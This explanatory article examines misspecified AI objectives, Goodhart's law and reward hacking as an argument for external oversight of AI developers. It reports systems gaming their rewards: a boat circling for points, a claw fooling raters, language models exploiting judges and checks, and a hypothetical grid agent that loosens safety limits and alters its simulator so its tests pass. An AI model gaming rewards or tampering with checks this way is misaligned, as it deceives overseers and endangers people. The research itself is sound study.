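# Misspecified objectives as a reason for external oversight of AI developers

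## What a misspecified objective is, and the argument built on it

An AI system has a misspecified objective when the quantity its designers train or tell it to maximise differs from what people want it to achieve. This happens often because training requires a numerical measure, and most of what people want from a machine is hard to quantify. Some researchers and policymakers see this as a reason for outsiders to monitor, audit or regulate the companies that build advanced AI. That conclusion also depends on several claims about how AI systems, companies and governments behave.

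OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives a simple example of a misspecified objective. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. In reinforcement learning, the program (the agent) tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that brought in more reward more likely. Most people take the point of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough to serve as the reward. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the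 wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

The *intended objective* is what the designer, or the public, wants from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The definition includes the public because a system can do exactly what its designer wants and still not do what the people who live with it want. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that the designer trains or tells the system to maximise instead. *Misspecification* is a difference between the two. In CoastRunners, the intended objective is to win the race and the proxy is the game score. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the intended objective, as the boat did by circling. Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when the proxy is a training reward.

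*Optimisation strength* is how thoroughly a system searches for high proxy scores, whether through more training, more search or greater capability. A clumsy agent would presumably have hit targets roughly in proportion to how far it got along the course, so the score would have looked like a fair measure of racing. It took a more thorough search to find the lagoon and to time the circling so that the agent reached the targets as they reappeared.

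It is hard to blame the circling on OpenAI's choice of reward alone. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning a small reward given on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best, and here they made circling better than racing. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, add that the reward cannot be judged apart from the setting. The same reward would probably not have taught the boat to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or if there had been no lagoon.

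Misspecification can also cause subtle failures that don't look like cheating. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, describe a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired. Its proxy objective was therefore resemblance to past hires, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Engineers noticed the problem only after several months. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice. Rudner and Toner think slow, subtle cases like this should concern policymakers more than spectacular ones, which engineers tend to catch before release.

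### How a current model gets its objectives

The language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants first learn to predict the next word. That is already a proxy for giving a sensible response, though a powerful one. Developers then train the models further by reinforcement learning. This training has no built-in score, as a game does, so someone has to construct the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three kinds in use: reward models, rule-based checks and language models acting as judges.

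A reward model is a second model trained to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives even odds when the scores are equal. The main model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

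The resulting score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what is good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a single number has to reflect everything people value in an answer, and that an authoritative tone or neat formatting can raise it without improving the answer. OpenAI's post on the boat had suggested human feedback as a remedy, and a little of it might well have kept the boat out of the lagoon. But raters can only reward what looks right to them. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge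 depth.

Automated tests don't rely on human impressions. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and gives a reward if the result passes. It is hard to pass such checks through flattery, but they are narrow. A lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation, and a correct answer in an unexpected form may get none. Checks on whether a model follows instructions are narrow too. A program can count the paragraphs in a summary without assessing its quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes models exploiting flaws in checks like these to collect more reward without doing the task better. Earlier researchers had responded by adding a reward model, or a language model that checks whether the answer meets the intent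 of the request. This requires extra memory and computing, and the added model is also only a proxy.

Written instructions leave out whatever the writer took for granted, even though they look closest to the intended objective because they can say in plain language what people want. Developers write grading criteria, called rubrics, for a language model to apply during training, and they and their users give the finished model instructions in ordinary prose. Rudner and Toner illustrate the omission with a robot that has to move a mug. The person asking also wants it done within a reasonable time and without breaking the mug or anything else, but would seldom think to say so.

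Someone or something must also judge whether the system has met the written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much can go wrong in that judgment. It grades the same answers twice under the same rubric, first with the judge that supplied the training reward and then with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) whose verdict must be unanimous. If the training judge's scores rise and the panel's do not, the model being trained has learned to exploit the judge. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the panel's members agreed with human graders in medicine and science at about 79 to 81, roughly as well as human graders agree with one another. The paper calls the panel a stronger reference but does not claim that its verdicts are the truth. Because both gradings use the same rubric, comparing them cannot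 reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

Wang and colleagues write r\*(x, y) for how good an answer y to a request x really is, and r̃(x, y) for the reward used in training. They call the reward misspecified when r̃ does not preserve r\*'s ranking of the answers. This definition is useful because it excludes harmless differences. A reward that doubled every true value would still rank every answer correctly, and problems arise only when a worse answer scores above a better one. Nobody can observe r\* directly, so developers mostly learn about misspecification when somebody notices behaviour that seems wrong.

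### Failures with other causes

A system can behave strangely even when its proxy is good. Rudner and Toner distinguish what the designer wants, the proxy the designer gives the system, and what the system does in use. Misspecification is a mismatch between what the designer wants and the proxy. In *misgeneralisation*, the behaviour departs from the proxy because the trained model pursues something other than its training objective in new situations.

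*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has a clear example. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but nothing in the training levels distinguished getting the coin from running to the right. The failure became rarer when the researchers made those levels more varied, without changing the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system is still competent at something. A system that gets stuck or acts at random has simply broken down, which is usually less dangerous than skilful pursuit of the wrong goal.

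The boundary between misspecification and misgeneralisation is less clear than the coin example suggests, because a reward that never distinguishes the coin from the end wall could itself be called incomplete. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say something close to this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They write that in specification gaming the specification is flawed, while misgeneralisation can occur when several different goals fit the specification equally well in training.

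The paper distinguishes both from misuse, in which a person deliberately directs a system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for instance by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also distinguishes them from ordinary mistakes. An AI agent running a power grid may have a good objective but might still overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A single incident can combine the four causes, but the distinction is useful to anyone checking on a developer. Misspecification and misgeneralisation are, on this account, properties of the system, so an examiner can in principle find them by studying the model's responses to given inputs. To find misuse and mistakes, the examiner also has to look at who is using the model and where.

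### The argument in six steps

*Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is older than modern AI. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its now familiar wording in 1997, when she was writing about British universities.

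The argument examined here applies Goodhart's law to *developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to support *external oversight*, which is monitoring, audit or regulation of a developer by people it does not control. Goodhart's law alone does not establish who should oversee whom. Monitoring is watching a developer's systems or conduct over time for signs of trouble. An audit is a structured examination of a developer's systems or practices against a stated standard, ending in a finding. In regulation, a public authority sets and enforces binding rules.

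Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The objectives that developers give AI systems are proxies for what people want.
2. Stronger optimisation can widen the gap between what a proxy rewards and what people intended.
3. That gap can cause serious harm.
4. Developers will not reliably correct the problem alone.
5. People outside the developers can detect the problem or limit it.
6. External oversight is worth its cost, and better than the alternatives.

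The conclusion depends on all six steps. Someone may accept steps 1 to 3, which are about machines, but reject step 4, arguing that a model that games its objectives is a poor product, so its developer has every reason to fix it. Someone else may accept that developers have bad incentives but doubt that an outsider could find what the company's own engineers missed.

Step 1 is the easiest to defend and, taken alone, the least alarming. OpenAI says in its post that imperfect proxies often work well, and much of the progress in machine learning has come on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find. Steps 2 and 3 are only claims about what *can* happen. The boat example shows that a thorough search can find a high score that doesn't serve the score's purpose, but weighing costs in step 6 requires some idea of how often this happens and how bad it gets. Establishing that is the hardest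 part of the argument, and moving straight from "can" to "will" skips it. The boat example also fits step 4 poorly, because OpenAI found the fault itself and published it. How much this weakens step 4 is debatable, since the failure was conspicuous and admitting it did OpenAI almost no harm.

The case for oversight does not depend on this argument alone. Misuse would be a reason for outside checks even if every proxy were perfect. As Rudner and Toner note, a system with a well-specified objective can still do damage if its designer is malicious or indifferent to the harm. Misgeneralisation can also lead to the harm in step 3, even when the objective has no fault.

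## When stronger optimisation of a proxy makes things worse

Stronger optimisation can widen the gap between a proxy and the intended objective without leaving anyone worse off. Suppose a company trains a tutoring program to raise test scores, and scores rise by 40 points while pupils' understanding improves by only 10 points' worth. The scores overstate the benefit, but the pupils have still gained. If training the program further erased that gain, pupils would be back where they started, and they would be worse off only if they ended up knowing less than before.

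"Harm grows with optimisation" can mean three things. As the proxy rises, true value (how well an outcome serves the intended objective) may rise more slowly, fall back to its starting level, or fall below that level. In the first case, the proxy only overstates the improvement, so the developer should keep optimising and an outside overseer would have little to object to. In the other two, optimisation should stop at some point because true value eventually falls.

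*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a proxy can fail when it is optimised. In *regressional* failure, selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. In *extremal* failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values, as happened with the CoastRunners score once the agent found the lagoon. *Causal* failure comes from optimising a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain. In *adversarial* failure, someone else exploits the proxy for their own ends, as website owners do when they stuff pages with search terms to climb the rankings. These categories explain why a proxy fails, but how far true value falls depends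 on further assumptions, chiefly about the errors in the proxy and what it leaves out.

### Choosing the candidate with the highest score

In the simplest model, a designer chooses among n candidates, such as draft answers or trained models. Each has a true value V, which the designer cannot see, and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is the error. The designer picks the candidate with the highest U. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

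Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations better than a random pick, compared with 3.24 if the designer had used a perfect measure. With a million candidates, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4, so the winner improves even though the proxy overstates its value by more.

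If large errors are more common, searching harder can instead make the outcome worse. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. Its standard deviation is 0.87, slightly less than before, so in a small sample this proxy might well look just as good. But the largest error is now typically around 10 among 1,000 candidates and around 100 among a million, while the best true value among a million is still only about 5. The candidate with the highest score therefore nearly always has a very large error and a true value close to average. The winner's expected true value is about 0.4 with 1,000 candidates and 0.04 with a million.

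Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the designer accepts any candidate that scores above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold, which has much the same effect as increasing n. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted candidates returns to that of unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the outcome is no worse than not optimising at all. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, that average rises without bound.

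If a proxy's error is independent of true value, selecting the candidates that score above a threshold cannot make their expected true value lower than the average for all candidates, because a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass. A fall below that average must have another cause.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the expected goal changes as they select a smaller and smaller fraction of top-scoring candidates. When both the goal and the error follow bell curves, the expected goal rises steadily. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the expected goal rises and then levels off. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because extra optimisation is useless but harmless. With a power-law error, a heavy-tailed kind like the 1/x³ example, the expected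 goal rises, drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. They call this the strong version, because among the top candidates a higher score now goes with a worse result. The harm is a loss compared with the peak, which matters a good deal if a developer has already passed it.

A heavy tail is not bad in itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let the goal follow a power law, and if its tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes a better guide at the extremes. This may be true of venture investing, where the rare enormous successes are real. Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading program with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

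For an evenly spread goal and a heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that stronger selection on a proxy can start to make results worse once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's spread to the goal's. By that rule, a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.9 is safe only for picking the top 49 percent, and one with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for the top 14 percent. Picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds don't carry over to other settings. When they gave the goal a power-law tail too and kept the ratio of spreads at 1 to 256, results began to worsen only at around the top one in four million.

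### Whether a penalty for drifting helps

Developers usually limit how far training moves a language model from its starting version by penalising the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the model's distribution of answers has changed. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting behaviour will avoid answers for which the reward is badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because the model can then get an arbitrarily large average reward while hardly changing.

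If rewards in the starting model follow the same 1/x³ tail, an answer scores above a million with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average reward goes up by at least 10. Because the model behaves as before 99.999 percent of the time, the KL divergence goes up by only about 0.0003 nats and true value stays roughly where it was. The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still allow true value to rise.

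They also checked two openly available reward models for heavy tails, a small one and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A dedicated search for high-scoring strings found one with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Producing that string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both models were small by today's standards, so heavy tails may exist elsewhere.

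The finding offers limited reassurance, because experiments had already found that optimising harder against a reward model can make answers worse. That should never happen if the model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

### When the worst outcomes have the largest errors

A proxy's errors are independent if their size and direction are unrelated to how good the answer is. That seems unlikely for a reward model that rewards an authoritative tone, because a fabricated answer may well depend on that tone more than a correct one does.

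Even when a proxy's error has light tails, it can limit how far optimisation raises true value if the error depends on true value, even in a way that looks mild. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Even so, extreme scores come almost entirely from ordinary candidates with large errors, because candidates with extreme true value are much rarer. However high the designer sets the threshold, the average true value of the selected candidates cannot rise much beyond one standard deviation above the mean.

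El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selecting for higher proxy scores makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. The goal is never above zero, and bad outcomes become exponentially rarer the worse they are. At every level of the goal, the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance, but its tail gets heavier as outcomes get worse. An extreme score requires an extreme error, and extreme errors are most common among the worst outcomes, so raising the score threshold selects worse and worse outcomes. A developer who checked this proxy for bias and typical error at every level of the goal would find nothing wrong with it.

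The case is artificial, built to show that such a collapse is possible. A small simulation by the same researchers is closer to a real product. A recommender chooses content for a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate how quickly exposure will change it. They compare 100,000 versions of the recommender and find a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual satisfaction. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, delivers an actual satisfaction of 986, while another version would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about practice, but it illustrates why a test on fixed data can miss the problem, since the recommender changes the user it is supposed to satisfy.

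### What the proxy leaves out

In the models so far, the proxy measures everything of value plus an error, but a proxy can also omit something of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another.

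In a small example, the person's utility is ln a + ln b, where a and b are amounts of two goods. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. The two amounts can add up to at most 10, and the proxy measures only a. The world starts with a = 2 and b = 5, leaving 3 of the 10 units unused.

| a (the proxy score) | b (left out of the proxy) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
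| 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8.87 | 1.13 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the machine can use the spare budget, and utility rises to 3.22. After that, each extra unit of a takes a unit from b, and utility falls. It is back at its starting level when a reaches 8.87, and it keeps falling. Increasing a from 9 to 9.99 raises the proxy by 11 percent but lowers utility by 4.5. Someone who saw only the early stage, when the proxy and utility rose together, might reasonably have concluded that a was a good measure.

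Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general under two conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Complete optimisation of any fixed, incomplete proxy then reduces utility below any given level, whichever algorithm the machine uses and however carefully the designer chose the attributes to include. They apply the model to a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall effect eventually becomes negative whichever two of these the proxy includes.

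The theorem depends on how low an omitted attribute can fall. If something prevents b from dropping below 2, the machine has to stop at a = 8 and b = 2, where utility is 2.77, which is below the peak but still above the start. Physical limits, laws or customers who leave can set such a floor. The theorem also requires that the goods compete. If the machine had to leave b at 5, it would stop at a = 5, the best point available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss this as a possible safeguard, because a machine that keeps every unmentioned attribute constant can improve its proxy only by improving utility. They admit that such a machine is hard to build, because it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

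### Revising the proxy at intervals

Both the theorem and the example assume that the machine's objective never changes, but developers often revise the objectives they set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore extend the model so that the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. Each new proxy should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses.

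In the example, a unit of either good uses one unit of budget, so the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At the start they are 1/2 and 1/5, so a is the right proxy. At a = 5 and b = 5 they are equal, and no further trade can help. Suppose the machine overshoots to a = 6 and b = 4, where utility is 3.18. The sensitivity of b is now higher, 1/4 against 1/6, so the person makes b the proxy and the machine moves back toward the best point. Leaving either proxy in place would end in disaster, but switching between them works well.

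Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure guarantees improvement until the leading sensitivities are equal, provided that the machine does not waste resources or change the world too quickly between reviews. If the machine might waste resources, the safest policy in their model is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy any amount of a good that the proxy omits for a trivial gain in the proxy. Regular revision works better still if the machine also leaves attributes the proxy does not mention unchanged, and the process then converges on the best possible state.

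This encouraging result weakens any argument that treats misspecification as fatal in itself. But to revise the proxy correctly, a person must know how much an omitted attribute matters at the moment, and designers often omit attributes because they are hard to measure, as community well-being is in the recommender example. The person must also notice the decline before it goes too far, and the machine must not interfere with the correction. Mistakes in the example are easy to undo because the machine can turn a back into b, but some real losses are permanent. The model does not establish whether the person revising the proxy should work for the developer or for somebody else.

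### Proxies that cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues examine whether an imperfect proxy can be safe to maximise. They count a proxy as ungameable if no change in behaviour that raises its expected score lowers the expected true reward. They find that almost no proxy can meet this standard when a system can choose any mixture of behaviours with any probabilities. The proxy must then rank every mixture exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every mixture the same value.

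The condition is stricter than ranking individual outcomes correctly. A proxy might give scores of 0, 9 and 10 to three outcomes with true values of 0, 1 and 10, which puts them in the right order. But switching from a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes to the certainty of the middle one raises the expected proxy score from 5 to 9 and lowers the expected true value from 5 to 1. So a reward that ranks every answer correctly can still lead a system to choose the worse of two gambles. This is because expected rewards are weighted averages, and two such averages move in the same direction under every possible shift in the probabilities only if one is a rescaled copy of the other.

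Skalse and colleagues also show that ungameable proxies exist when the system has only a finite set of possible behaviours. Restricting what a system can do may therefore prevent gaming where a better reward cannot. A proxy counts as gameable if even one harmful change is possible, but training may never produce that change. In the example, a system that could choose the best outcome would do so under either measure.

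### How much a safe objective has to specify

Even if no practical proxy is perfect, a good enough one might still keep a very capable system from causing disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's wishes such a proxy would have to contain. The paper studies *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. It assumes that the system has an accurate model of how the world works and picks the course of action that maximises the proxy.

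They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is a system that acts with no knowledge of the world or of its designer's wishes. It is useless and fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The second is a highly capable system that maximises an arbitrary objective, and it might rearrange the world to suit that objective and leave little that people value. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two. The threshold can be no higher than the first baseline, so "catastrophe" here means doing worse than a useless machine and doesn't imply a particular death toll.

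Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information required for the expected true reward to reach the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(v, q)

- I is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. The designer has to supply at least this much, in code, instructions, examples or preference data.
- v is the safety threshold, on a scale where true rewards lie between −1 and 1.
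- q is roughly the true reward that results from maximising an arbitrary objective. More exactly, it is the average of that reward plus half its standard deviation.
- D(v, q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. It grows as the threshold rises further above what an arbitrary objective would achieve.
- p measures how attainable outcomes are. For any one outcome, it is the chance that a capable system trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might be. The formula uses the value for the most attainable outcome.

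Dividing by p makes sense because specifying one safe outcome is not enough. The system may be unable to reach that outcome, so the designer in effect has to specify alternatives. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the designer needs to specify roughly a million safe outcomes.

With a threshold of 0.5 and q equal to 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is manageable. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes. The theorem does not specify p, and nobody has measured it for a real system.

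Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The number of outcomes seems plausible if each outcome is a complete record of everything that happens. The terabyte figure is more doubtful as an estimate of D, because D depends on how hard it is to identify a *safe* outcome, however long its description is. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would reach a terabyte only if q were about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

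A more basic difficulty is that the theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning about one tells you nothing about the others. But someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can work out that one in Lyon would be too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and all members of a group have the same reward. They argue that the requirement would stay just as large, but their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. A grid operator who can't bring about one exact sequence of sensor readings may still be able to bring about countless others that are equally good. If some group is nearly always attainable, p is close to 1 and the limit in the numerical case drops to 2.33 bits. The result is better evidence that a designer can't list safe outcomes one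 by one than that a system can't learn what makes outcomes safe.

The theorem also assumes a near-perfect maximiser, and Marklund and colleagues show that relaxing this assumption changes the conclusion. They start the system from the best ignorant behaviour and penalise it for departing from that, with a setting that controls how hard it optimises. However few bits the designer supplies, there is some proxy and some setting at which the system does better than ignorant behaviour, as long as some of the best ignorant policies would turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. A moderately capable system can thus do better than either a useless one or an unlimited one. But the proof shows only that a suitable setting exists, not how to find it, and the improvement may be slight.

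Their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid shows how competence can be dangerous. The agent is rewarded for having fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the count and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A designer who foresaw this could easily forbid it, but the authors argue that there are too many such possibilities to foresee them all, which is also why they recommend updating the objective as the system works.

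### Finding the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that if true value peaks and then falls as a proxy is optimised, nobody can locate the peak in advance for a general-purpose AI system. Finding it would require knowing how the gap between the proxy and the intended objective behaves at the extremes, and nobody can specify the intended objective precisely enough to work that out. They add that the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They therefore regard the harmful case, in which further optimisation reduces true value, as a plausible default and call for a limit on optimisation.

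The part about prediction is persuasive, because changing the tail of the goal in the models above moved the downturn from about one candidate in 256 to one in four million, and no developer could tell from ordinary data which of these applied. The downturn may also be temporary. In numerical calculations by El-Mhamdi and Hoang with log-normal errors, which are also heavy-tailed, the goal rose, fell and then rose again, although they warn that the computation may be unreliable.

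The claim that harm is the default is harder to justify. Maier and colleagues argue for it but do not prove it, and not knowing where the peak lies is not evidence that it is near. A developer can also detect an unpredicted decline by checking a sample of results against a more careful and expensive measure during training. That check is imperfect for the same reasons as any other proxy, but it only has to show that results are getting worse.

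Most of the theorems describe the limit where the number of candidates goes to infinity or the machine optimises completely, but real training stops after a finite time, often deliberately early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that their results for independent errors don't strictly apply to an algorithm that changes its own environment, and much of the worry about deployed systems concerns such algorithms. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers typically freeze a model's parameters before release, so the finished system is not explicitly maximising anything, though it may behave as if it were. They leave the question of when such a system is safe to future work.

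## Experiments on optimisation strength and specification gaming

Testing these theorems on a real system requires a measure of true value to compare with the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model in place of human raters to provide that measure.

### Proxy scores against a gold standard

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. Because the gold model could grade answers cheaply, they could keep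 optimising long after a study with human raters would have become too expensive.

They optimised in two ways: by *best-of-n* selection, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning. For both methods they measured the KL divergence from the starting model and took its square root, d. With the gold score set to zero at the start, two simple curves fitted the results:

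- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gold score, α reflects the early benefit of optimising, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

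If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n performs best at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The whole gain would be lost at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion candidates. With these values, a developer could pass the peak by accident but could hardly end up with worse results than at the start. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each round of training can move the model further.

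With larger proxy models, the gold score rose higher and began to fall later. When Gao and colleagues replaced their usual language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same divergence. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it helped about as much as stopping earlier.

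The gold model stands in for people, but it is the same kind of system as the proxies. If they share blind spots, the experiment would make the proxies look safer than they are. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found a similar decline in methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and optimised cautiously where the proxies disagreed, which almost eliminated the decline for best-of-n and reduced it for reinforcement learning. In the 2026 study of rubric-based training, the panel of judges has much the same role as the gold model.

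### Sudden drops, and when to stop

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, so a developer who occasionally sampled the true score would see the decline coming. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found less gradual declines in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and made the agents more capable by, for example, using larger networks, training for longer or allowing finer control of actions.

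In the traffic setting, the agent controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The intended objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks helped the traffic to merge. Agents with networks above a certain size instead stopped a car on the slip road, which kept the motorway clear. The few cars stuck behind it barely lowered the average speed, but they never finished their journeys.

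Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes phase transitions. They make it harder to monitor a developer, because tests on weaker agents would have shown the proxy and the true reward rising together. The other four proxies were also wrong, but greater capability did not reveal this.

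In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues studied how often the decline happens and whether a developer can stop optimising in time. They used small artificial environments where they could compute the true reward exactly, and found that it rose and then fell in about a fifth of their runs.

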